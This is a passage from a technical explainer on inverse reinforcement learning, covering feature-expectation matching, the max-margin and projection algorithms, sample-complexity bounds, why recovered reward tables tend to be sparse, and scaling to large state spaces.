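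Abbeel and Ng mention the limiting case of one feature for each state-action pair, in which the weights amount to a table with a value for each pair rather than just each state. They point out that a learner could then represent any reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) add the drawback that such a learner starts with essentially no knowledge of which policies are better than others.

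### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng summarise a policy by its feature expectations, a vector with one entry per feature:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(x_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right].$$

Each entry of $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of one feature when the agent follows policy $\pi$, averaged over the possible starting states. Since the reward is a sum of the features weighted by $w$, the average value of the policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$.

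In the corridor, suppose that each state has its own feature and the agent starts in s2. "Always right" then has the feature expectations (0, 1, 9), because the agent spends one step in s2 and a discounted total of nine steps in s3. "Always left" has (9, 1, 0).

A learner doesn't know $w$, but if its policy has the same feature expectations as the expert's, the two policies have the same value whatever $w$ is. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take this fact as the starting point for a whole family of methods. An approximate match is nearly as good. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations. If the learner's are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of them, then

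$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert \mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the true weights to sum to at most 1, so the vector $w$ can't be longer than 1. Gammelli and colleagues require a match from every starting state, which is stricter than matching the average.

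The learner estimates $\mu_E$ by averaging over the demonstrations, which requires the states the expert visited but not the actions the expert took. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of learning to drive from a video that shows how the car moves but not what the driver does.

### The max-margin and projection algorithms

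Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for finding a policy that matches. Both assume that the learner can compute an optimal policy for any reward it tries. The max-margin algorithm works like this:

1. Start a list with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with $\lVert w\rVert_2 \le 1$, under which the expert beats the best policy on the list by the largest margin $t$.
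3. If $t \le \varepsilon$, stop.
4. Compute an optimal policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

When the loop ends, for any weights of length 1 or less, at least one policy on the list scores at most $\varepsilon$ below the expert. This includes the true weights, so at least one of the policies is nearly as good as the expert under the true reward.

Step 2 resembles Ng and Russell's linear program, but the limit on the length of $w$ makes it a quadratic program. Support vector machines, a standard classification tool, solve the same problem to find the widest gap between two sets of points. Here one set contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the policies on the list.

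Without the true reward, the learner can't tell which policy on the list is the good one. A person can try out the policies and pick one, or the learner can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its policies, so a second quadratic program can find the mixture closest to the expert, which is at most $\varepsilon$ away. A mixture of $k+1$ policies is always enough. Syed and colleagues show how to turn any mixture into a single randomised policy with the same value. In each state, this policy takes each action in proportion to how often the mixture takes it there, giving later steps less weight.

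The projection algorithm needs no quadratic program during the search. It tracks one point, $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of its current mixture. In each round it uses $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$ as the reward weights, computes an optimal policy for them, and moves $\bar\mu$ in a straight line towards that policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point closest to $\mu_E$.

For example, suppose the expert always moves right from s2 and the algorithm starts with "always left". The first reward is (0, 1, 9) − (9, 1, 0) = (−9, 0, 9). "Always right" is optimal for this reward and matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops.

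An expert might instead start in s2 every day and toss a coin to decide whether to go left or right for the whole day. The expert's feature expectations are then (4.5, 1, 4.5), which no deterministic policy has. Beginning with "always right", the algorithm computes the reward (4.5, 0, −4.5) and finds "always left". It then moves $\bar\mu$ to the midpoint between the two policies' feature expectations, which equals the expert's. The resulting mixture follows each policy with probability one half, choosing at the start of the day as the expert does.

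Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, show that the projection algorithm is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a convex function over a shape that may have too many corners to list. The corners here come from deterministic policies, and a 128 × 128 grid with four actions has $4^{16,384}$ such policies. At each step, the method needs only the best corner in one direction, which ordinary planning finds. Zahavy and colleagues also let the algorithm take weight away from unhelpful policies added in earlier rounds. With this change, the distance to the expert shrinks geometrically, and the algorithm converged faster in their tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator.

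### A guarantee about the policy

Abbeel and Ng note that neither algorithm necessarily recovers the expert's reward, and the corridor example shows how far off the weights can be. When the expert always moves right, the projection algorithm returns (−9, 0, 9) if it starts with "always left", but about (−4.7, −4.3, 9) if it starts with a policy that shuttles between s1 and s2. The tables differ only because the first policy, which is chosen arbitrarily, is different.

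The result is worse with the coin-tossing expert. Under the reward table (4.5, 0, −4.5), the expert makes a mistake every day it goes right. Starting with "always left" reverses the signs, so the days it goes left become the mistakes. The table (1, 0, 1) would make both choices optimal, but neither run produces it. The mixture still earns exactly what the expert earns under any table.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that matching the expert's feature expectations guarantees the learner will do almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly. In their driving simulator, a deliberately bad driver had 2.23 collisions and left the road 8 times per second, and the projection algorithm reproduced both figures. Their own algorithm assumes that no feature has a negative weight and looks for the policy that outperforms the expert by the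 most under the least favorable such weights. Taught by the same driver, it drove faster and had no collisions. This improvement depends on knowing in advance which features are good. Someone who doesn't know can include each feature together with its negative, but then this algorithm just imitates the expert too.

### The 128 × 128 grid

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithms on grids of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of 16 × 16 cells. Each region had one feature, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere, so the 256 cells in a region shared one weight. The agent could move in the four compass directions, but 30% of moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The discount factor was 0.99.

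Abbeel and Ng set each region's reward to zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise drew it uniformly between 0 and 1. They then rescaled the rewards to sum to 1 and discarded grids with fewer than two rewarded regions. The rewards were sparse by design, with about six of the 64 regions having one.

They compared their method with three ways of copying the expert:

- The first repeats the expert's action in any cell where it has seen the expert, and acts at random elsewhere.
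- The second chooses actions at random, with the frequencies it has observed in the whole region.
- The third always takes the expert's most common action in the region.

With the 64 features, a learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than with any kind of copying. The two methods that copied by region did better than copying by cell when demonstrations were scarce, but they never reached the expert's level, because a single rule for all 256 cells in a region is too crude. When Abbeel and Ng gave the algorithm the locations of the regions with rewards, but not the sizes of the rewards, it needed even fewer demonstrations.

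It makes sense that the method did better than copying by cell, because a few trips are enough to show which regions the expert heads for, while copying it everywhere requires seeing what it does in most of the 16,384 cells. The test also favoured the method. The regions fitted the true reward perfectly, and the reported score was that of the best policy on the list, which can be identified only by knowing the true reward.

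In the 2004 experiment, the projection and max-margin algorithms converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) derives a better theoretical convergence rate for the max-margin version, but wrongly cites this experiment as confirmation.

### Five driving styles

For the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, which ranged from avoiding all collisions to hitting as many cars as possible. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and the driver could use any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane, with zero meaning a collision.

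The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection. They judged that it imitated every style, although they couldn't measure its loss without a true reward. Their figures support that judgment overall. The "nasty" demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%. The match was weaker for the middle lane, where the demonstrator spent 47% of the time and the learned policy only 32%.

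Most of the weights look sensible, such as the penalty for collisions in the careful style, but some are harder to interpret. In one style, the demonstrator drove off the road on the right and returned only to hit cars, spending 71% of the time off the road. Yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the verge beside it (0.059 against 0.056), presumably because the distance features offset the difference.

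### How many demonstrations are enough?

Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ compared with the expert if the number of demonstrations is at least

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Let $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ be 0.1, an average loss of 0.1 per discounted step, and let $\delta$ be 0.05. The formula then gives about 100,000 demonstrations with one feature for each of the 64 regions, and about 44 million with one for each of the 16,384 cells.

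The bound is very loose, since the learner in the experiment needed only a few demonstrations with 64 features. Much of the gap comes from the proof, which requires each entry of $\mu_E$ to be accurate to within $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ so that the whole vector is close even if every entry is off. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many demonstrations, so dividing it by $\sqrt{k}$ takes $k$ times as many. But if the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the error in the value can't exceed the largest error in any single entry, so dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ is unnecessary.

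Syed and Schapire use this argument for their own algorithm and believe that it covers the projection algorithm as well. If the other sources of error are negligible, their bound gives these numbers:

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 64, one per region | about 100,000 | about 14,000 |
| 16,384, one per cell | about 44 million | about 24,000 |

Even so, the guarantee in the second row is weaker than the one in the first. If we describe the same grid by a table, each region's reward appears 256 times, so we have to divide every reward by 256 to keep the sum of the weights at 1. The agent can then receive a reward of at most about 0.004 per step, and a guarantee that it loses no more than 0.1 is useless. A useful guarantee would need a much smaller $\varepsilon$ and therefore many more demonstrations.

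More features can also take more computing time. Syed and colleagues repeated the grid experiment on grids from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 cells, giving the learner the expert's exact feature expectations so that they could compare computing time alone. On a 48 × 48 grid, one version of Syed and Schapire's algorithm took 35 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value with 64 regions, and 1,402 seconds with 2,304 regions, where every cell is its own region. A single linear program that solves for the discounted number of times the learner takes each action in each state took 9 seconds with 64 regions and 11 seconds with 2,304.

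### Taxi routes

Many different mixtures of policies can match the same expert's feature expectations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the matching distribution over paths with the highest entropy, which favours no path more than the match requires. If the effects of actions are certain, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The algorithm fits the weights by raising the weight of any feature that the demonstrators collect more of than the model predicts and lowering the weight of any that they collect less of.

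Ziebart and colleagues' model assigns probabilities to whole routes, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's expert chooses one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. An expert who compares only the two possible first turns takes each with probability one half, so the route with its own first turn has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each.

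Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their model of the road network has over 300,000 states, one per road segment, but the reward uses only 22 features, which describe the type of road, its speed, the number of lanes and the turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, roughly 1,850, and tested them on the other 7,403. A reward table would have needed a separate value for every segment, and the values for segments that no driver used in the training trips would have been guesses.

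Given the start and destination of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. A model in the style of Ramachandran and Amir, with the same features, reached 77.3%, so learning the weights mattered much more than the choice between these two models of the driver.

Gleave and Toyer warn that this form of the method encourages risky behaviour when the effects of actions are uncertain, and recommend a later version for such cases. The problem doesn't arise on a road map where every turn leads to a known road.

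### The price of features

If the features can't express the true reward, the learner can't find it, however many demonstrations it is given. Suppose the corridor has only two features, one for being in s1 and one for being in s2 or s3. An expert who always moves right from s2 has the feature expectations (0, 10), and so does an agent that moves back and forth between s2 and s3 forever. The agent matches the expert perfectly by the learner's standard, but under the true table (0, 0, 1) its value is about 4.7 and the expert's is 9.

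Abbeel and Ng note that when the features are slightly wrong, performance degrades in proportion to the largest gap between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the features. Syed and Schapire give the factor as $2/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.99, a gap of 0.005 in the reward can therefore reduce the value by up to 1. In the corridor, the gap is 0.5 and the factor is 20, so the bound is 10, which is at least as large as any possible loss.

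*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies a learner who lacks some of the features that matter to the teacher. It defines "teaching risk" as a measure of how bad a policy can be for the teacher while looking optimal to the learner. In its experiments, a teacher who first explained the features that most reduced this risk did consistently better than one who explained random features.

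This approach still needs a set of features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses the same kind of weighted sum, says that people can write features by hand, an algorithm can learn them, or a large language model can propose them from a description of the task. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) points out that using one indicator per state avoids the problem in a finite environment. There is no such safe choice when states are continuous. Abbeel and Ng left the automatic construction of features, and rewards that are not weighted sums, to later work.

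With enough data, a reward can use both features and a table. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) compared several rewards on a road network with 200 million states. One used a weighted sum of road features. Another had a separate parameter for each of the network's 360 million connections, with a penalty that kept most of them near their starting values. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a stretch of road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The separate parameters corrected the error for that stretch alone, whereas changing the weight for private roads would have affected every road marked private.

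In tests on nine metropolitan areas, the weighted sum predicted 45.5% of car journeys exactly, and the separate parameters predicted 49.3%. However, the separate parameters gave the routes people took a far lower probability on average, with a negative log-likelihood of 26.7 against 3.9 for the weighted sum (lower is better). The best reward on both measures added the separate parameters to a neural network that used the road features. It predicted 50.3% of journeys and had a negative log-likelihood of 2.9.

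## Why recovered tables often have a few high values

Recovered reward tables often have a high value in one or two states and zeros elsewhere. The zeros often come from the method rather than the expert's behaviour, and when they do, we can't conclude from the table that the expert cares only about those one or two states.

### Sparse, extreme and spread-out tables

A reward table is sparse if it is zero in all but a few states, like (0, 0, 1). It is extreme if its entries are at the limits the method allows, like (−1, −1, 1) when entries must lie between −1 and 1. In a spread-out table, such as the posterior mean (−0.25, −0.25, 0.5) from the Bayesian calculation, most entries are neither zero nor at a limit.

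The number of zeros means little by itself, because adding a constant to every value can remove them all without affecting behaviour. For example, the table (−1, −1, 1) has no zeros but is equivalent to (0, 0, 1). Fu and colleagues subtracted a constant from each reward function in their 16-state experiment before plotting it, so that they all had the same mean. Whether most states share a single value is therefore more informative than whether that value is zero.

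### Four tables from the same behaviour

With the penalty included, Ng and Russell's linear program for the corridor maximises

$$3.8\,R_3 - 2\,R_1 - 1.8\,R_2 - \lambda\,(|R_1|+|R_2|+|R_3|),$$

with each entry between −1 and 1. We can solve for each entry separately. Lowering R1 from 0 to −1 adds 2 to the margins and λ to the penalty, so it pays only if λ is below 2. Lowering R2 pays if λ is below 1.8, and raising R3 pays if λ is below 3.8. All the resulting tables meet the optimality conditions, so those conditions don't change the answer:

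| λ | Recovered table | Preferences it implies |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | s3 is best, s1 and s2 are equal |
| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | s3 is best, then s2, then s1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | s3 is best, s1 and s2 are equal |
| above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | none |

The expert always moves right in every row, but s2 has a higher reward than s1 when λ is 1.9 and not when it is 1.5 or 2.5. If a wall separated s2 from s3, an agent with the table (−1, 0, 1) would stay in s2, while an agent with either neighbouring table would be indifferent between s1 and s2.

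The entry for s3 is the last one left because the expert ends up there and stays, so a reward in s3 best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. States the expert only passes through tend to have smaller coefficients, and the penalty removes their entries first. R2 has the smallest coefficient because a low reward in s2 has two opposing effects. It makes turning back from s3 less attractive, but also makes setting off from s1 slightly less attractive.

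Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has a critical λ, and that the table of zeros is a solution whenever λ is at or above it. In the corridor, the critical λ is the largest coefficient, 3.8. They suggest finding a value just below the critical one by trial to get the "simplest" reward, which here is (0, 0, 1). They also note that the limit on the entries doesn't affect which of them are zero. With a limit of 100, the corridor's answer would be (0, 0, 100).

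This rule is convenient because the same λ can have very different effects in different problems. Zhu and colleagues used λ = 2 on their 16 × 16 grid, and in the corridor, λ = 2 happens to be the exact boundary between two of the tables. But because the rule selects the simplest table, the simplicity of that table isn't evidence that the expert's reward is simple.

### Penalties, priors and missing evidence

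The Gradient compares the penalty to regularisation in supervised learning, which discourages needlessly complex models. Regularisation usually protects against noise in the data, but the corridor has no noise because the observer knows the whole policy. The penalty there only helps to choose among tables that fit equally well.

Whether entries become zero depends on the form of the penalty as well as its size. If the program penalised the sum of the squared entries instead of their absolute values, the corridor's table at λ = 1.9 would be about (−0.53, −0.47, 1), and a larger λ would shrink all three entries without making any of them zero. The absolute-value penalty grows at a constant rate as an entry moves away from zero, so an entry with a small coefficient stays at zero. A squared penalty grows very slowly near zero, so every entry with a non-zero coefficient keeps some reward.

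Laplace and Gaussian priors have the same two effects on the most probable table, since their logarithms contain these two penalties. Ramachandran and Amir describe both as suitable for problems with "parsimonious reward structures", but only the Laplace prior tends to produce exact zeros. These zeros appear in the most probable table but not in the posterior mean, which averages over many tables, so an entry there is zero only if its possible positive and negative values happen to cancel.

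Komanduru and Honorio minimise the sum of the rewards' absolute values for two reasons. It promotes sparse rewards, which fits the idea of simplicity, and it limits the effect of errors in transition probabilities estimated from data. The resulting error in any margin is at most the largest error in the inequalities' coefficients multiplied by this sum. Their table for the corridor, (−0.1, 0, 1), has a sum of 1.1 and margins of at least 1, so it still explains the expert's behaviour if every coefficient is off by 0.9.

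That is a good argument for small rewards but not for zeros, and their program doesn't return the sparser (0, 0, 1.11). Minimising the number of non-zero entries is a hard problem in general, and the standard substitute, minimising the sum of absolute values, doesn't always give the same answer.

A zero can also mean that there is no evidence about a state's reward. If a fourth state lay behind a locked door, with no choices to make inside, its reward would not appear in any of the margins, and the linear program would set it to zero for any positive λ. A posterior would show that this reward is unknown, but a single sparse table gives the state the same zero as one the expert is known to be indifferent about.

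*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) examines an extreme case, in which a learner on a grid has only one demonstration to learn from. A basic method rewards the learner only when it does exactly what the expert did, so the reward is zero almost everywhere. These zeros reflect how little data there is. The method also puts high values in the wrong places, because every step along the way earns as much as reaching the destination. In the corridor, rewarding the states in a demonstration that starts at s2 would give (0, 1, 1).

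Filling in the zeros requires another assumption, which can also fail. In the same work, rewarding states according to their straight-line distance from the demonstration left the learner stuck in squares that were close to the goal on the map but cut off from it by barriers.

### Test problems with few rewards

Many recovered tables are sparse because the researchers chose test problems with sparse rewards. Ng and Russell's 5 × 5 grid had one rewarded square, and about 90% of the regions on Abbeel and Ng's 128 × 128 grid had no reward. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses sparse rewards in two grids, one with 4 goals in 100 squares and another with 6 in 225, alongside two tasks in which rewards depend on nearby objects.

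Such tests are useful because anyone can see whether a method has found the goals, but they favour methods biased towards zeros. On the smaller of those grids, a table of zeros has the right value in 96 of the 100 squares. A researcher who tuned λ on corridors with the true table (0, 0, 1) would choose a value between 2 and 3.8, and would then recover (0, 0, 1) from any other expert who always moves right.

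*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) makes a related criticism. Many researchers choose rewards at random, which gives problems with so little structure that an algorithm can do well by finding only the goal. The paper proposes two problems in which the route also matters. In one, the agent must walk along a narrow passage to reach a slightly better corner without falling into a pit. In the other, the states along certain paths to the goal also have rewards. Some of the algorithms' solutions to these problems sent the agent into a pit or failed to get it out by the fastest route. A test that only required finding the goal would not expose these mistakes.

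Some tests, however, use dense rewards. Ramachandran and Amir drew their true rewards from Gaussian distributions, so practically every state had a nonzero reward.

### Models with a single goal

Some methods require sparsity. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the expert's recorded actions into groups and explain each group with a reward that is positive in one state, called a subgoal, and zero in all others. They model the expert's choices with the softmax formula, as Ramachandran and Amir do. The number of groups isn't fixed in advance, but the prior favours a small number. To save computation, they allow only states that the expert visited to be subgoals.

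Suppose an observer sees one move right in s2 and one in s3 of the corridor, and assumes that both serve the same goal, which must then be s2 or s3. With a reward of 1 and $\alpha = 1$, the two moves have a probability of 0.60 if the goal is s3 and 0.19 if it is s2. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the observer is now 76% confident in the table (0, 0, 1) and 24% confident in (0, 1, 0), which is just as sparse. This observer could not infer a table with a penalty in s2 from any behaviour.

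Michini and How tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid where the true reward was a randomly weighted sum of the distances to six reference squares, so it varied across all 400 states and wasn't sparse. The demonstrations were five walks of 15 actions each from the same starting square. The single-goal model matched the expert's actions as closely as Abbeel and Ng's method and other methods that could use the distances directly.

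This is good evidence that sparse rewards can reproduce behaviour that comes from a spread-out reward, and so that a good fit doesn't show that the expert's reward is sparse. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because Michini and How counted errors only over the states and actions in the demonstrations. The model had a lot of freedom to fit these, since there were at most 75 recorded actions and it could use any visited state as a goal.

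The method has a clearer advantage when an expert pursues several goals. In another experiment, the demonstrator visited four places in turn and returned to the start. The three methods that look for one fixed reward failed to settle on a good policy, while the single-goal model found all four places. Each of its rewards is simple, but together they describe a round trip that no single table over positions can represent.

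### Sparsity in the expert's mistakes

Zeros can also come from the behaviour if the expert's choices are partly random. Compare the sparse table (0, 0, 1) with (0, −1, 1), which adds a penalty in s2. An expert who always takes the best action moves right in every state under both tables. But in s3, a softmax expert with $\alpha = 1$ wrongly moves left 29% of the time under the first table and only 14% under the second, because the penalty makes turning back a worse mistake. In s1 the error rates are similar, at 31% and 33%.

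An observer who sees enough of these mistakes can tell the tables apart without knowing $\alpha$. Under (0, 0, 1), the log odds of moving right are 0.81 in s1 and 0.9 in s3, a ratio of 0.9. Under (0, −1, 1), they are 0.72 and 1.8, a ratio of 0.4. Multiplying the table or $\alpha$ by any positive number leaves these ratios unchanged. This is why the single rewarded state in Fu and colleagues' experiment was more than an artefact of a penalty. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves guarantees for experts who make such random mistakes and excludes deterministic experts, because the randomness makes the reward identifiable.

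Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, simulated softmax experts on a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects. Each expert cared about two of the reward's 16 possible features. They used a Gaussian prior, which doesn't force weights to zero, and report that the 14 irrelevant weights still came out near zero. But after they scaled the true and recovered weights to length 1, the average distance between them was 1.36. Two unrelated sets of weights would be about 1.41 apart, so this result is at best weak evidence that the method found the sparse pattern.

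### For and against assuming sparsity

If the behaviour fits more than one reward table, an observer may have good reasons to start from a sparse one. A person can read and check a few numbers more easily than hundreds. Many tasks also have a goal, such as a parking space or the exit of a maze, and little distinguishes the other states. Ramachandran and Amir say that many real-world problems have negligible rewards in most states.

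Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there is no general consensus on how to select one reward from the feasible set. In their example, an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Sparsity doesn't help to choose between these explanations. In the corridor, "likes s3" is (0, 0, 1) and "dislikes s1" is (−1, 0, 0), so each has one non-zero entry. The linear program selects the first because its margins add up to 3.8 instead of 2. Under the second table, the expert would also have no reason to stay in s3 rather than step back into s2 and return.

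Shehab and colleagues also appeal to Occam's razor, but they look for kinds of simplicity other than sparsity. Their rewards may change over time, and one of their algorithms finds the reward that changes as few times as possible. Another approach is to look for rewards built from as few features as possible. A reward can be simple in either sense without being sparse. For example, "avoid swamps" is a single weight on a single feature, but it puts a negative entry in the reward table for every swamp square.

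Costs of this kind are common. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017) uses a grid with a large reward for reaching the centre, a fixed reward term for every step, and further rewards or costs for types of terrain such as mountains, swamp and forest. The goal may be obvious to an observer, who mainly wants to learn how the agent weighs the types of terrain. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model is similar, since it takes the destination as given and learns the costs of the roads. A sparse table would keep the goal, which the observer already knows, and drop the terrain or road costs.

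A fixed penalty per step is less of a problem. If an agent loses 1 in every state except the goal, where it stays forever, its table is a constant, which doesn't affect its behavior, plus a single positive entry. The constant can't be ignored if reaching the goal ends the task, because it then affects how long it is best for the agent to continue.

### A changed corridor

The choice between sparse and spread-out tables doesn't matter as long as the agent stays in the environment where the expert acted. Suppose the corridor's true table is (0, −1, 1), perhaps because the floor in s2 is wet. The expert always moves right, and an observer who runs the linear program with λ = 3 recovers (0, 0, 1). No other λ would return the true table, because the penalty removes the entry for s2 before the one for s1.

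Someone now adds a third action in s1, a jump that reaches s3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves the agent in s1. An agent that keeps jumping until it succeeds has a value $V$ in s1 of

$$V = 0 + 0.9\,(0.4 \times 10 + 0.6\,V),$$

which gives $V = 3.6/0.46 \approx 7.83$. The jump avoids s2, so its value is the same under both tables, but the value of walking is not:

| Reward table | Walking through s2 | Jumping | Better choice in s1 |
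|---|---|---|---|
| True: (0, −1, 1) | 7.2 | 7.83 | jump |
| Recovered: (0, 0, 1) | 8.1 | 7.83 | walk |

An agent that plans with the recovered table chooses to walk. It expects a value of 8.1 but gets 7.2, which is about 0.63, or 8%, less than the best possible value, which it would get by jumping. If the true penalty in s2 had been less than about 0.30, walking would have been the better choice and the missing penalty would have caused no loss. With a penalty of 5, the loss would be about 4.2.

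Lazzati and Metelli call it overly optimistic to pick any reward that fits and plan as if it were the true one. Here, though, more cautious rules lead to the same mistake of walking, which is a reasonable choice given what the observer has seen. Among the feasible tables with entries between −1 and 1, walking is better under about 65% and jumping under about 35%. Walking is also better under the average of these tables, and its worst-case loss is smaller, at 1.57 compared with 2.35 for jumping.

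More demonstrations in the old corridor wouldn't help, because the expert would keep moving right. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how errors in estimating a reward affect planning in a new environment, after someone has chosen which of the equivalent rewards to estimate. The corridor has no estimation error, so the whole loss comes from that choice. Seeing the expert jump even once in the changed corridor would be much more useful, because an optimal expert wouldn't jump if the reward were (0, 0, 1).

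*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured losses of this kind in a simulated recommender system. The researchers increasingly withheld each task's preferred genre, which pushed the best policy into states that the original behaviour rarely reached. Two existing methods lost about 17 percentage points of the achievable return for every additional 10 percentage points of time spent in those states. The paper's method, which learns from several tasks together, showed no clear decline. Plausible changes to the dynamics didn't provide a comparable test in two other environments, a set of four rooms and a simulated highway, because ordinary behaviour there had already revealed the features that mattered to the reward.

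## Large finite state spaces: data and computation

A person can work out a table of three rewards by hand, but a 128 × 128 grid needs 16,384 rewards, and Google's road network has 200 million states. Critics of large tables say that demonstrations can't supply enough evidence to fill them, that the tables take too long to compute, and that they are useless in states they don't list. These objections need separate answers, because a faster computer can't make up for missing evidence, and more evidence about the listed states doesn't supply rewards for the others.

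### Entries without evidence

The entries in a table share no information, so only the expert's behaviour links the rewards of different states, and this link weakens with distance. Suppose the corridor has 50 states, the reward is 1 in the last one, and the demonstrations start in the state next to it. The expert moves right, for a discounted return of 9. The reward in s1 would have to be much larger than 1 before the expert turned around, so the demonstrations barely constrain it.

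If all other rewards are zero, walking to s1 takes 48 steps and is worth $0.9^{48} \times 10 \times R_1$. The expert's behaviour is therefore consistent with any reward in s1 up to about 141. With 100 states, the limit is about 27,000. As in the three-state corridor, there is no lower limit. If the prior already restricts rewards to between −1 and 1, the demonstrations add almost no information about the rewards of distant states.

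More demonstrations from the same starting state don't provide information about s1, but the learner may not need it. A learner that starts next to the last state can do as well as the expert without knowing anything about s1. Far fewer states may matter than there are on the map. For example, to calculate their average reward, Lazzati and Metelli only need to identify the states the expert visits and the actions it takes there. Rare states then determine how much data they need. If a state appears in one demonstration in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

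### How much expert data the feasible set requires

Recovering the entire feasible set faces a stricter limit. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that the number of expert samples must grow in proportion to the number of states. This holds even when the expert is deterministic, the observer can choose any state and see what the expert does there, and the environment is a linear MDP, in which transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of $d$ known features of the state and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this linear structure lets a learner find a good policy with an amount of data that depends on $d$ and not on the number of states.

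The proof uses a one-step task with $N$ states and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The only feature is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so $a$ earns an unknown reward $w$ in every state and $b$ earns nothing. If the expert chooses $a$ everywhere, any $w \ge 0$ explains its behaviour. If it chooses $b$ in one state and $a$ in the rest, the choice of $b$ requires $w \le 0$ and the choices of $a$ require $w \ge 0$, so $w$ must be 0. One unseen choice can reduce an infinite feasible set to a single reward, and the observer has to see the expert's choice in almost every state to rule this out.

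Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) state the bound in *Reward Compatibility* as at least $N$ samples. This is correct if the observer must almost never fail. An observer who accepts being wrong one time in ten can stop after about nine tenths of the states, so the number of samples needed is still proportional to $N$.

The difficulty in this theorem comes from the $N$ choices that the observer hasn't seen, rather than from the use of a table, since the example has only one unknown number, shared by all the states. Features don't remove this difficulty and can even make it worse. With separate entries for each state and action, the unseen choice in this one-step task would leave open only which action is better in that state. The 2025 paper extends the bound to environments that restrict the transitions but not the rewards, where the argument relies on this simpler kind of uncertainty.

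Lazzati and colleagues show that one sample per neighbourhood is enough to reconstruct the expert's policy when nearby states have similar features and the expert's choices in those states also have similar features. The first condition is not sufficient on its own. If the observer already knows the expert's policy, the dependence on $N$ disappears.

The result also depends on how strict the feasible set is. In the one-step task, let $w = 1$ and let all 16,384 states be equally likely. An expert that chooses $b$ in one state loses about 0.00006 on average. That one choice is enough for the feasible set to exclude $w = 1$, just as it excludes $w = -1$, under which the expert would be wrong in all 16,383 other states.

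### Reward compatibility

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli's answer is to measure how badly a reward fits. For a reward $r$, they define its non-compatibility with the expert as

$$C(r) = J^*(r) - J^E(r),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the best achievable return under $r$, and $J^E(r)$ is the expert's return, both averaged over starting states. The feasible set contains the rewards with $C(r) = 0$. A positive threshold admits rewards that almost fit.

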